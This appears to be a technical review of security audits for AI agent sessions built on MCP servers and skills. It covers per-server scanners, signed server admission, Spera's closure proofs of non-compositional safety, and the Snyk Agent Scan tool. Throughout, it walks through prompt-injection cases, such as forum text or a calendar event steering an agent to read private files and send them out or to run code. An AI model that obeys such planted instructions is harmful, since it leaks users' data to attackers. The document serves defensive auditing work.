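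In this case the staging tool overstepped its limits, so an accurate check of the server would have caught it. Huang and colleagues warn of a chain that is harder to catch, in which one tool writes an attacker's text to a file and another later reads it, each staying within its own limits. They didn't test such chains, but Radosevich and Halloran's RADE attack works in much the same way, since the attacker's text stays in a file until a tool retrieves it.

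Suppose a notes server saves the forum thread to the project folder on Monday. On Tuesday the user starts a new session with only F and M. According to the tool list, the capability union is C(F) ∪ C(M), which includes access to private data and a way to send it out but no source of untrusted content. But when F opens Monday's notes, it returns the stranger's instructions. An auditor should therefore count any tool that reads files as a source of untrusted content, unless something controls who can write to those files.

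### Skills

A skill has no equivalent of a tool's argument schema, and its effect depends on what else is in the session. An instruction to report every fixed bug to the project's followers does nothing in a session with only F. If M is present, the same instruction can lead the agent to send private information to outsiders. A reader can't tell what the skill can do from its text without also knowing which tools it will have.

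If the skill includes scripts, an auditor should look at the program that runs them. The maintainers' blog post describes an attack in which a malicious calendar event reached an agent through a calendar server and caused damage through a local code-execution tool. They conclude that a single injected instruction can make any agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or was built into the host. A host that can run a skill's scripts without a sandbox therefore has this access before the user loads any skill.

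### What can change after approval

The July specification allows a server to change its tool list over time, but not from one connection to another or as a side effect of another request. A server that follows this rule will not reveal extra tools because of an earlier call, but the protocol cannot enforce it.

A client is notified of such a change only if it has asked for notifications, and even then the specification only recommends that the server send them. The client may also treat each list as fresh for a period given with the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Until the host requests the list again, it may be working from an old one.

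The code can change while the list stays the same. Users often run a local server from a package published online. If the command that starts the server doesn't fix a version, the next start may download a newer release with the same descriptions but different behaviour. A review of the old code doesn't cover the new release, which is one reason for proposals to admit only servers with an attested identity and contents.

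Adding a server during a session can make previously harmless instructions dangerous. Suppose the crash-report session begins with only W and F, and the stranger's reply tells the agent to send out a password file, which it has no way to do. An hour later, the user connects M to write to a colleague. The stranger's instructions are still in the context, and the agent now has the means to follow them. A reviewer who considers only M, or only the tools, will miss this, so an audit repeated after such a change should also cover what the model has already read.

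These changes may become more frequent. The Model Context Protocol's August 2026 roadmap includes "progressive discovery", in which a server will offer a few tools at first and reveal more as the conversation narrows. A host that loads tool definitions on demand has the full list of tools, but with progressive discovery an audit will also have to cover tools the host hasn't seen yet.

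## The case for checking each server

Several of the attacks described so far relied on a fault in one server, which a reviewer could have found by examining that server alone. A per-server scan checks a server's security in this way, without considering what else the user has installed. Even someone who worries about combinations has good reasons to put most of the effort into these scans.

One reason to check each server is that it has an owner who can fix it. The file converter's maintainer, for example, merged the fix that Snyk supplied. But nobody publishes the combination of that converter and a fetch server on a particular user's computer, so there is nobody to report it to.

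Everyone who installs a server can also reuse the same check. A thousand servers need a thousand scans, while checking every possible pair would take 499,500. Snyk already publishes audits of individual skills. Snyk's *web-fetch-to-markdown* (2026) rates a skill that fetches web pages as medium risk because the skill exposes the agent to text written by strangers.

A reviewer who reads only a tool's description will also miss some faults. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a server for viewing and editing text files. When a call asks it to view a folder, the server checks only that the folder's path is complete, then puts the path into a command and runs it. A specially written path can therefore make the server run any command.

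The same example shows why a session audit needs to check each server. An auditor who trusted the description would leave code execution out of the capability union, unless another server supplied it.

### Reading the code and running it

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a two-stage scanner that lists a server's risky capabilities.

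The static stage searches the server's code and tool descriptions for patterns listed in a rulebook, without running anything. For example, a Python call that starts another program is evidence that the server can execute commands. This search is fast, but it can flag harmless code and miss disguised code.

The sandbox stage runs the server in an isolated container. A test program connects to the server as a client and sends tool calls with hostile arguments, such as file paths that lead outside a permitted folder. Meanwhile, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records the programs the server starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. The scanner works out the server's capabilities from this record, so the server's programming language doesn't matter.

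Each capability adds to a risk score according to its severity and the strength of the evidence. The scanner then suggests restrictions, such as giving the server access only to the folders it needs.

The researchers tried both stages on nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

| Language | Servers | Caught by static stage | Caught by sandbox stage | Sandbox scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
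| Python | 2 | 2 | 2 | 34.2 and 48.5 |
| JavaScript | 7 | 0 | 7 | 60.7 to 65.3 |

The static stage missed all seven JavaScript servers because it can't yet analyse that language. The sandbox caught all nine servers, but the test included no harmless ones, so a scanner that flagged everything would have done equally well. Five of the JavaScript servers also got the same score, 60.7, although their faults ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The monitor may have picked up something these servers have in common, such as the normal activity of the software that runs JavaScript. "Caught" means the scanner found some risky capability, which may have had nothing to do with the planted fault.

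The ratings are hard to use for deciding which code to reject. The researchers suggest rejecting new code if its risk is rated critical, but none of the nine servers received that rating. They also ran the static stage on MCPTox, a collection of malicious tool descriptions based on 45 real servers. The static stage flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%), but its ratings were 92.3% low and 7.7% medium, so the suggested rule would not have rejected any of the samples.

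### Tracing data through a server

Knowing that a server can run commands doesn't tell a reviewer whether an attacker can choose the command. Hou and colleagues built MCP-BiFlow to answer that question by tracing data through a server's code in two directions. On the request side, it looks for paths from a tool call's arguments to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file. On the return side, it looks for paths from outside content or sensitive internal data to the result that the server sends back. The analysis goes as follows:

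1. MCP-BiFlow finds the code that handles each tool. Developers do this in many ways, so it recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of directing a call to the right function.
2. It marks where data enters and where it could do harm.
3. It follows the data forwards from each entry point and backwards from each point of possible harm, and keeps the places where the two searches meet.
4. It discards any path that an effective check in the code blocks. A language model helps to identify sources and to judge checks, but only in ambiguous cases.

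The third step can be written as

I_op = R^f(S_req) ∩ R^b(K_op)

I_ret = R^f(S_ext) ∩ R^b(K_ret)

where R^f is everything the forward search reaches and R^b everything the backward search reaches. S_req stands for the call's arguments, K_op for sensitive operations, S_ext for outside content and K_ret for the tool's results.

In the crash-report example, server W has a request-side path from the address in the model's call to the web request. W's fixed list of addresses blocks that path, so MCP-BiFlow should discard it. The return-side path, from the text of the forum page to W's result, remains. A session auditor can use this path to identify W as a source of untrusted content, though the path isn't a bug, since W is meant to fetch pages.

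The researchers tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and it found 30. The best of four other tools, MCPScan, found 11, and the widely used CodeQL found one. The 30 include the faults in the file converter and the Amazon cloud server that Snyk had attacked. Because every case in the test was vulnerable, these figures don't measure false alarms.

In a larger survey of 15,452 server repositories, MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of similar warnings. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers and rejected the other 431 cases. Hou and colleagues caution that the share confirmed isn't a direct measure of precision, because they confirmed only cases that met a strict standard for reporting to the owner. Users should still expect to spend a lot of time on warnings that don't lead to a confirmed vulnerability.

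Of the 118 confirmed paths, 111 let an attacker run code, and the other seven involved database queries or web requests. All of them end in a sensitive operation, so the survey provides little evidence of how well the return-side analysis works by itself. MCP-BiFlow also assumes an honest publisher and doesn't check tool descriptions for malicious instructions.

### Whether owners fix what a check finds

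Other faults depend on a server's configuration, which its code may not show. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026 and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting. Of those servers, 380 didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control access. Padilla also requested each server's tool list twice, 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, to detect unannounced changes.

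Padilla claims that analysing source code alone would have missed three of the published flaws. That is doubtful for at least one, in which a server put a user's text into a database query without checking it, because MCP-BiFlow looks for this kind of path. Padilla worked alone and hasn't yet measured how often the automated tests are wrong, although he verified the 68 reports by hand.

Some owners fixed their servers within a day of his report, while others didn't respond for weeks or had abandoned the project. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes similarly mixed responses. The maintainers of a server for managing Kubernetes clusters replied after more than two months that they had patched it. The Archon OS team dismissed a report because their program was only a local app for now, and Microsoft answered that its MarkItDown server was working as designed.

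A fix also has to reach users. Snyk's database entry for the file converter's bug, *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties* (2025), recorded that the maintainer had added the fix to the main code but hadn't yet published it. Anybody who installed the published package then still got the bug.

Scan results for servers on the internet can go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. A vulnerable server may reappear at another address, where the old scan result no longer identifies it.

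### Attested admission

A scan result is useful to a host only if the host can tell which server it is connecting to. Metere proposes that each server publish a short signed document at a fixed location on its own web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and clearance (the level of sensitive data it may handle). It can also list the addresses from which the server may operate.

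Before the first tool call, the host checks the following, in this order:

1. The document has the right format and describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the key that made it.
3. The key is on the host's own list of trusted keys.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The host allows this key to vouch for the clearance claimed.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The clearance is high enough.
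8. The server's address is on the document's list, if it has one.

In the strict version of Metere's product, any failure blocks the connection. The open version gives a warning and lets the host decide.

Clearances are ranked. The default scheme runs from public (0) through internal (1), confidential (2) and restricted (3) to two higher levels. A server with clearance s meets a required level r when

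rank(s) ≥ rank(r)

so a server cleared for confidential data passes if the host requires internal and fails if it requires restricted.

The required level is supposed to reflect how sensitive the data is, but the host just looks up a level that the operator set for each server in advance. Suppose server M has clearance for internal data and the operator has set its required level to internal. If F then reads a confidential file, M still passes the check, because reading the file doesn't change the required level. The operator can set the right level for M only by anticipating what the other servers might give the model to send.

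The signature doesn't cover the server's code or its tool list, so either can change while the document remains valid. Metere says a separate monitor should detect such changes. He also says the scheme doesn't inspect the data crossing a connection or stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools.

In Metere's tests, the host rejected all 14,378 of a language model's forged documents, which isn't surprising because the model didn't have a trusted key. An earlier test was more informative because it showed that the host would accept a genuine document from the wrong address, which led to the last check on the list.

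Few hosts can use the scheme fully yet. Google publishes no such document for its Gmail server, so Metere's host relies on a locally signed description of that connection. According to Model Context Protocol, the scope of MCP's Security Interest Group includes server identity and attestation, and changes to a server after approval.

### Who is responsible for the combination

Suppose all these checks work perfectly on the crash-report session. Servers W, F and M have no bugs or malicious code, the reviewer has recorded their capabilities correctly, and each has a valid signature and a high enough clearance. The stranger's forum reply can still lead the agent to read a password file and send it away. Researchers have also proved formally that checking every part accurately is not enough to check the whole.

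A strict reviewer might restrict F to the project folder. This would protect the password file, but not a database password in the project's configuration file, which F has to read to do what the user asked.

Defenders of per-server checks can accept all this and reply that the host and the user are responsible for the combination. The user chose the servers and the host connects them, while a server's publisher can't know what else a user will install.

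Anthropic gave a version of this reply in February 2026. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a user who asks Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar and "take care of it". One event contains instructions to download and run a program. Claude reads the event through the calendar connector and uses Desktop Commander, a local server that can execute code, to follow the instructions.

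LayerX, a security vendor, gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it fell outside the company's threat model because users choose which local servers to run and what to permit. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes a spokesperson saying that the victim must also have installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts. Anthropic recommends the same caution as with any third-party software. LayerX researcher Roy Paz answered that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who must secure what.

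The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) take a similar position on local servers. Their *Security Policy* points out that a malicious local server can execute code as soon as somebody runs it. The official libraries don't protect against this, and anyone who wants to run a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves.

Anthropic is right that the attack depends on the user's settings, and LayerX's term "zero-click" obscures this. A developer may also have good reason to use both a calendar and a tool that runs code, so a host that banned the pair would block legitimate work. But Anthropic's reply relies on the user knowing what each server can do, foreseeing what the servers can do together, and reconsidering this whenever one of them changes. With a dozen servers, the user would have to consider 66 pairs and 220 groups of three.

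Checking servers is harder than the comparison with third-party software suggests. People can usually judge an ordinary program by itself, because a calendar program doesn't open a command line when an invitation tells it to. In an agent's session, the model can read the invitation and then open the command line. A user who lets Desktop Commander run without asking for approval probably has their own requests in mind, but the permission also covers requests that the model gets from a stranger's calendar event.

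*MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025) quotes an early version of MCP's principles, which required users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Anthropic's reply shows that the user consented, but not that they understood. For the user's consent to cover the combination, the host would have to warn them, before they turned off the prompts, that anyone who can add an event to their calendar may be able to run code on their computer.

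## The case for auditing the combined set

Few users will think through every combination of their servers each time they connect a new one. A program can check all the combinations at once with one short calculation on the capability union.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes this calculation and proves that checking components separately can't replace it. Both results are correct and an auditor can use them today, but some of the paper's other claims are false.

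### Rules and closure

Spera treats each capability as a point and uses rules to describe how capabilities combine. A rule has one or more inputs and an output, and it fires only when all its inputs are present. In his main example, a trip-planning agent can book a flight only after it has found the best price and checked the visa requirements. Points linked by such rules form a directed hypergraph, which differs from an ordinary diagram of arrows because one arrow can start from several points.

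The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything reachable from A by applying the rules. To compute it, start with A and keep adding the outputs of rules whose inputs are all present:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {v : there is a rule S → v with S ⊆ Cᵢ}

Here S is the set of a rule's inputs and v is its output. The number of capabilities is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing new, and the set at that point is cl(A).

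The auditor also chooses a set Z of forbidden outcomes, such as a leak of private data. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains none of them:

A is safe ⇔ cl(A) ∩ Z = ∅

Adding capabilities can enlarge a closure but never shrink it, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. If the closure of a session with 12 servers contains nothing forbidden, the auditor has cleared all 4,095 combinations of those servers at once.

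### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's proof needs only three points. Call them a, b and z, let z be forbidden, and let the only rule be {a, b} → z. Then

cl({a}) = {a}

cl({b}) = {b}

cl({a, b}) = {a, b, z}

The sets {a} and {b} are safe, but their union is not, which completes the proof.

The danger comes from the rule having two inputs. If every rule had only one input, anything reachable from two sets together would be reachable from one of them alone, so the union of two safe sets would always be safe. An auditor who draws ordinary arrows from one capability to another can therefore represent the danger only by adding an artificial point that means "both a and b".

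Spera's proof rules out a check that accepts every server that is safe by itself and also guarantees that every combination is safe. Spera goes slightly too far in concluding that a system relying only on component checks is incomplete however carefully its developers design the components. A registry that checked servers one at a time could still prevent the theft in the crash-report example by refusing every server able to send data out. But it would then refuse server M, which the user needs.

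The proof also does not show how often dangerous combinations occur. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) call it a "structural existence proof on abstract graphs", cite it only as a reason to examine the whole set of installed skills, and measure the rates themselves.

Spera found at least one step that depends on several others together in 42.6% of 900 runs of ordinary tasks from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public benchmarks for agents that use tools. An automated rule identified the dependencies, and Spera plans to repeat the count on data with independent labels. The figure suggests that such steps are common, but not that they are dangerous. For example, booking a flight would count if it required both a price and a visa check.

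A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), blurs this distinction by describing planning errors from the earlier study as cases where two safe sets combine to reach something forbidden. But an agent that books a flight before checking the visa has only done things in the wrong order. The paper also attributes the 42.6% to a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmarks named in the original paper.

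### The crash-report session

In the crash-report session, W brings in untrusted content, F can read private data, and M can send data outside. Three more points describe what an attacker could achieve with these capabilities. "Steering" means that the attacker's text influences the model's tool calls. A "steered read" means that the attacker influences which private data the agent reads. A "leak", the only one of the three that is forbidden, means that the data reaches the attacker.

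The rules are:

- Steering rule: {untrusted content} → steering
- Reading rule: {steering, private reading} → steered read
- Leak rule: {steered read, outside sending} → leak

These give the following closures:

| Servers | Capabilities supplied | Added by the rules | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | Untrusted content | Steering | No |
| F | Private reading | Nothing | No |
| M | Outside sending | Nothing | No |
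| W and F | Untrusted content, private reading | Steering, steered read | No |
| W and M | Untrusted content, outside sending | Steering | No |
| F and M | Private reading, outside sending | Nothing | No |
| W, F and M | All three | Steering, steered read, leak | Yes |

A reviewer who checked each server and then each pair would miss the leak. Checking groups of three would reveal it, but not an attack that needed four servers. Computing the closure of the union reveals the leak without the auditor having to guess how many servers an attack needs.

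"Safe" here means only that the combined capabilities cannot produce a leak. With W and M, a stranger's forum post could still influence the messages the agent sends to colleagues. An auditor who wants to prevent this can add the rule {steering, outside sending} → steered message and forbid that result. W and M would then fail the check as a pair.

The answer also depends on where the auditor expects untrusted content to come from. Wang and colleagues use 10 forbidden patterns, one of which is any combination of reading files and sending data over the network. This pattern doesn't require untrusted content, so it would flag F and M. Spera's method can give the same result if the auditor adds the rule {private reading} → untrusted content, which treats file-reading tools as sources of untrusted content. Cases like the saved forum notes are a reason to add this rule, but if outsiders can't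 write to the user's files, it produces a false warning whenever a session has both F and M.

### The counter-based algorithm

Going through every rule again in each round wastes time. Spera avoids this by giving each rule a counter that starts at its number of inputs. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Mark the session's capabilities as reached and put them on a list.
2. Take one capability off the list and subtract 1 from the counter of every rule that has it as an input.
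3. If a counter reaches 0, the rule fires. Mark its output as reached and put it on the list, unless it was already marked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

For W, F and M together, the counters change like this:

| Taken off the list | Steering rule | Reading rule | Leak rule | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| Untrusted content | 0 | 2 | 2 | Steering |
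| Private reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Outside sending | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| Steering | 0 | 0 | 1 | Steered read |
| Steered read | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leak |
| Leak | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The running time is O(n + mk), meaning it grows at most in proportion to n + mk, where n is the number of capabilities (including outcomes such as the leak), m is the number of rules, and k is the largest number of inputs of any rule. Each capability goes on the list at most once, which accounts for n, and each of the m counters goes down at most k times, which accounts for mk. In the example, n = 6, m = 3 and k = 2, so n + mk is 12. The table shows six removals from the list and five subtractions, for a total of 11 steps.

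A host that records which rules fired can also explain a warning. In this case, it could tell the user that web pages can steer the agent, that a steered agent can read private files, and that M can send their contents out. Anyone can check the explanation by applying the rules in the same order, though this confirms only that the leak follows from the rules, not that the rules are right.

### Minimal unsafe sets

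A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. One example is the lethal trifecta of exposure to untrusted content, reading private data and sending data outside, because the three together can cause a leak but no two of them can.

The rules also produce minimal unsafe sets that contain intermediate points, such as the set of steering, private reading and outside sending. This set matters when the user disconnects W after the agent has read the stranger's reply. No server supplies untrusted content any more, but the instructions are still in the model's context, so the auditor should count steering as present from the start.

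Minimal unsafe sets also help an auditor decide what to remove. Suppose the session has a tool that runs code, and the auditor adds the rule {steering, code execution} → leak. Untrusted content and code execution now form another minimal unsafe set. Disconnecting M would break up the trifecta but leave the second set intact, whereas removing untrusted content would break up both.

A company that checks many sessions against the same rules could compute all the minimal unsafe sets in advance and compare each session with the stored list. This works because, as Spera proves, a session is unsafe exactly when its capability union contains at least one of these sets. But the list can become very long. If an attack has 20 steps and the attacker can carry out each one with either of two capabilities, there are 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, or more than a million, although 41 rules describe the whole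 attack. Computing the closure for each session avoids the list.

### Re-auditing after a change

When the user adds a server, the host can continue from the last result. Suppose the session starts with W and F. The calculation ends with the leak rule's counter at 1, because the rule is missing only outside sending. If the user then asks to connect M, the host adds outside sending to the list, the counter falls to 0, and the rule fires. The host can run this check before it shows M's tools to the model. Even before the user asked to connect M, the host could have warned that any server able to send data out would make a leak possible.

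The same approach works when the auditor adds a rule, perhaps because researchers have found a new way to send data out. If the session is missing even one of the rule's inputs, the closure stays the same, and the check takes as many steps as the rule has inputs. Otherwise the host adds the rule's output and continues computing the closure, which takes O(n + mk) steps at worst.

Removing a server is harder because something else may supply the same capability. If the session also has an email server, disconnecting W doesn't remove steering, since strangers can still write to the user's inbox. So the host can't just delete everything W made reachable. In the original paper, Spera recomputes the closure from the beginning.

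In the follow-up, Spera proposes a database method called DRed, short for "delete and rederive". It deletes everything that may have depended on the removed item, then restores whatever the remaining capabilities can still produce. He gives its running time as O(|Δ| · (n + mk)), where |Δ| is the size of the change, compared with O(|V| · (n + mk)) for recomputing from scratch, where |V| is the number of capabilities. But both figures are for a larger calculation that also works out what each possible addition would make reachable. A host that only needs to check whether the current session is safe can recompute from scratch in O(n + mk), which takes almost no time with a few dozen capabilities.

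### Claims that fail

Spera also claims that closure gain is submodular, meaning that a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Closure gain is the number of new points that a set of capabilities makes reachable, counting the capabilities themselves. His three-point example contradicts the claim. Starting from nothing, a and b each have a gain of 1, but together they have a gain of 3 because they also reach z. Adding b therefore gains one point by itself and two if a is already present.

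If capability gains are submodular, an agent can choose new capabilities greedily, taking the one with the largest gain each time, and always achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible gain. Without submodularity, that guarantee fails. Suppose the agent may add two capabilities. Capabilities c and d each unlock one more, while a and b unlock ten more together but none separately. Counting the two capabilities added, the greedy method picks c and d for a total gain of 4, although a and b would have given 12.

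An auditor doesn't need the greedy method, but the error matters in practice because a server can add more to a session than it adds by itself. Contrary to Spera's claim, *Unsafe Only in Combination* treats the combined risk of untrusted content, private data and outside destinations as possibly greater than the sum of their separate risks.

Spera also falsely claims that testing whether a given set B is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems with no known fast general method. A fast method is to compute the closure of B to confirm that B is unsafe, then remove each member in turn and confirm that what remains is safe. This takes |B| + 1 closures, where |B| is the number of members in B, so the total running time is O((|B| + 1)(n + mk)). If the problem were coNP-complete, this procedure would prove that P = NP, which is still an open question. The trifecta needs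 four closures, all of which are in the table for the crash-report session.

His proof starts from the problem of testing whether a set is a minimal transversal, which he also takes to be hard. A transversal is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a given collection, and it is minimal if every member is needed. You can test this just as quickly, by removing the members one at a time. Finding every minimal set is a different and potentially much larger task, as the attack with 20 steps shows. Spera repeats the coNP claim in the follow-up, where he also calls listing all minimal transversals a central open problem and later cites a fast algorithm for it.

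The paper's most ambitious part is what Spera calls the "safe audit surface", a map of what an agent can safely gain next. Part of the map is the near-miss frontier, which lists each capability that is the only missing input of some rule. Spera argues that a longer safe route to a new capability begins on this frontier, but this is false when the session lacks two of a rule's inputs. If the session has only M, for example, adding private reading is safe, but private reading isn't on the frontier because the reading rule also needs steering, which the session lacks.

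The map also ranks possible additions by how many permitted capabilities they would unlock. The follow-up's definition of this ranking leaves forbidden outcomes out of the count but doesn't exclude additions that lead to them. In a session with W and F, the only permitted capability still missing is outside sending, so it would rank first even though adding it completes the leak. An auditor using the map should compute a closure for each suggestion before accepting it.

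Spera has already changed some of the other claims. An earlier version of the paper had theorems about learning rules from examples, about rules that fire only with some probability, and about attackers who add rules. The newest version lists these topics as open problems. The three-point proof and the counter-based algorithm don't depend on any of the claims that fail.

### Older versions of the result

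Spera describes his theorem as the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional "in the capability-composition setting". Researchers in other fields had already shown that secure parts can form an insecure whole. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough's work on non-interference, which means that users with access to secrets cannot affect what other users see. McCullough showed that two systems can each have this property, yet the system formed by connecting them can lack it.

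Android phones provide a more practical precedent. An app that can read the user's contacts may have no internet access, but it can pass the contacts to another app that has it. Wang and colleagues mention COVERT, which analysed how permissions leak between apps, and MR-Droid, which extended such analysis to 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs. They point out that Android passes messages between apps by fixed rules, whereas a language model decides whether to make the calls that connect an agent's tools.

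The mathematics is even older. Spera's rules are Horn clauses, logical statements of the form "if a and b, then z", and his closure is the set of everything that follows from them. Spera acknowledges this and cites a 1976 result by van Emden and Kowalski as the basis for his planning theorem. In the follow-up, he calls the connection classical and says his contribution is to make it exact and use it to import methods from database theory.

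Spera also defends the originality of the first paper by comparing it with assume-guarantee reasoning, an established method in which engineers prove that a component behaves correctly as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. He says that this method checks a fixed combination for a property chosen in advance, while a closure shows everything that a growing set of capabilities could reach. This fairly describes why the closure is useful for agents, whose users keep adding tools.

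He also says that assume-guarantee reasoning can't prevent the failure in his theorem, because no component breaks its guarantee. This is less convincing, because F is safe on the assumption that only the user influences which files it opens. Connecting W makes that assumption false, and an engineer who checked it for the combined session would find the problem. That still supports auditing the combined set, but it weakens the claim that older methods couldn't prevent the failure.

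So the theorem is a simple case of something that researchers have known for decades. It is still useful to an auditor, and the closure calculation is more trustworthy because it rests on well-tested logic. But the theorem's age matters for the commercial claims, because Spera has a financial interest in presenting the approach as new. He works at the company Minerva CQ, and the paper says that a provisional patent covers its methods, under a title that refers to safety verification using "directed hypergraph closure".

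### Capabilities that never expire

In Spera's closure, a capability stays available permanently once a session has reached it. He contrasts this with Petri nets, an older way of modelling processes, where a step can use up its inputs. The assumption keeps the calculation fast because the order of events can be ignored. According to Spera, it moves planning from a much harder class of problems to one that a computer can solve quickly.

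However, auditing the closure sometimes produces warnings about attacks that can't happen. Suppose the user lets the agent send a single message to a colleague, and the host withdraws M as soon as the message is sent. The user then connects W and asks the agent to read the forum. By the time the agent reads the stranger's instructions, it can no longer send anything. But if the auditor counts every capability the session has had, the closure contains untrusted content, private reading and outside sending, so the auditor reports a leak.

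An auditor can avoid this warning by starting again from the current capabilities whenever the host removes one. This is safe only if the auditor also includes anything that outlasts the server, such as a stranger's instructions in the context or in a saved file. Zheng and colleagues' model checker accounts for the order of events, but it has to search through possible sequences.

Lack of detail causes further false warnings. If a single point represents all outside sending, M gets the same warning whether it can write to anybody or the host limits it to colleagues. The auditor can reduce such warnings by using a separate point for each case. But Spera shows in the follow-up that his framework is equivalent to a variable-free version of the rule language Datalog, so it can't express a general rule such as "if the agent has read file x and sends a message containing x, then x leaks". The auditor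 would need a separate point for every file, or a method that follows the data itself.

The framework also has no direct way to represent a safeguard. Adding a capability never shrinks the closure, so modeling an approval prompt as another capability can't make an unsafe session safe. The auditor has to change the rules instead, for example by removing the leak rule if the user must approve every message. Removing that rule is justified only if the user would notice a bad message.

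These limitations mostly produce unnecessary warnings, whereas a missing rule or a wrong label can hide a real attack. If the auditor labels a web tool as only reading pages, and overlooks a leak like the one through Claude's choice of links, the closure won't contain outside sending, and the calculation will wrongly classify the session as safe. The labeling method therefore matters more than the speed of the closure calculation.

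*Unsafe Only in Combination* describes a shield that can act on a dangerous combination without refusing the whole session. The shield gives each combination a weight and, when the agent makes an unsafe tool call, looks for the smallest change that makes the call safe. Across tasks from three benchmarks, 27.03% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 1.18% succeeded with the shield.

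## How a session audit is carried out

The closure calculation can only be as good as the list of capabilities that goes into it, so most of the work of a session audit comes first. An auditor has to:

1. find every configuration file from which the host loads servers and skills;
2. list the tools and skills that these files add to the session;
3. label each one with its capabilities;
4. draw a graph of how instructions and data could move between them;
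5. search the graph for forbidden patterns;
6. report each dangerous path, with the smallest change that would break it.

Snyk's open-source program Agent Scan does much of this. It began as Invariant Labs' MCP-scan, and Homebrew's *snyk-agent-scan* package still lists the old name. Version 0.6.0 came out in mid-August 2026 and was the latest release at the end of that month, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Snyk plans to deprecate the 0.5 versions.

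### Finding what the host loads

Agent Scan looks for configurations in four places: an administrator's settings for the whole computer, the user's own settings, the project folder, and installed extensions. In the crash-report example, the user might have F in their own settings, W in the project folder and M in an extension. An auditor who read only the user's settings would find only F and see nothing wrong.

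According to Snyk's README file, which TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan* reproduces, Agent Scan doesn't yet check every place where six of the 14 agents it covers can load servers or skills. With Google's Gemini CLI, it misses servers in project folders and extensions. With Claude Desktop, it finds servers in the user's settings but not in extensions, which were the subject of LayerX's report on the calendar attack.

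The auditor also has to work out which files apply at the same time. A scan of the whole computer can find W in one project and M in another, although no session has both. A single capability union would then produce warnings about attacks that can't happen. It is better to compute a separate union for each host and project and add the host's built-in tools to each, since the server configurations don't list them.

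### The risk of listing a server's tools

A scanner has to connect to a server to get its tool list. To connect to a local server, it has to run the command that the configuration file's author put in the file. A developer who scans a downloaded project's configuration before trusting it may therefore run an attacker's code.

Santilli reports in *Execute First, Ask Never* that Agent Scan 0.4.3 ran each configured command without showing it or asking for consent, and hid the server's output by default. In his test, the command sent the names of the computer and its user to a listener he had set up, but the scanner reported only that it couldn't start the server. When he ran the scanner without naming a file, it found the servers in his Cursor settings, started them and sent their tool descriptions to Snyk, again without asking.

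Santilli reported the problem on 28 February 2026. Snyk reproduced it on 9 April and closed the report on 15 April as an accepted risk, paying $100. The company compared Agent Scan with its older command-line tool, which can also run a project's code. Santilli, a former Snyk employee, objected that the older tool has to run build software to do its job, whereas people use Agent Scan to decide whether a configuration is safe to run. Snyk reopened the report the next day and promised to ask before running a server, show its output and document the risk.

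Snyk kept the main promise. Its package page for version 0.5.0 already describes a consent prompt, and the current program shows each server's command or web address and lets the user decline it. But the user has to judge the command before the scanner has reported anything about the server. A command that starts a package by name looks ordinary whatever the package does, so it is still important to follow the advice on Snyk's repository page and scan untrusted configurations in a sandbox.

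Asking for consent can also leave gaps in the inventory. If the user declines a server, Agent Scan never contacts it and so can't retrieve its tools. Scans that run in the background for a company's security team don't start local servers unless somebody changes the default. In either case, F's tools could be missing from the results, and the session would appear to have no access to private files. The auditor should record F's capabilities as unknown and not rate the session "safe".

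Some scanners avoid the risk by only reading files. PyPI's *mcpscan cli*, for example, makes no network calls, according to its makers. But such a scanner can't check which tools a remote server currently offers.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs introduced toxic flow analysis in July 2025 to find dangerous combinations of tools before an attacker does. An agent can use its tools in any combination, so the company argued that a security check has to consider every combination.

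Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) divides the method into two steps. The first step builds a flow graph, which shows the possible orders in which the agent could use its tools and records how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The second step finds and scores the tool sequences that would break a security rule.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the labels that the scanner used for this:

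| Label | Meaning | Server in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | An outsider may have written the tool's output | W |
| Private data | The tool gives the agent private data | F |
| Public sink | The agent can use the tool to send information to an attacker | M |
| Destructive | The tool can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a file or sending money | None |

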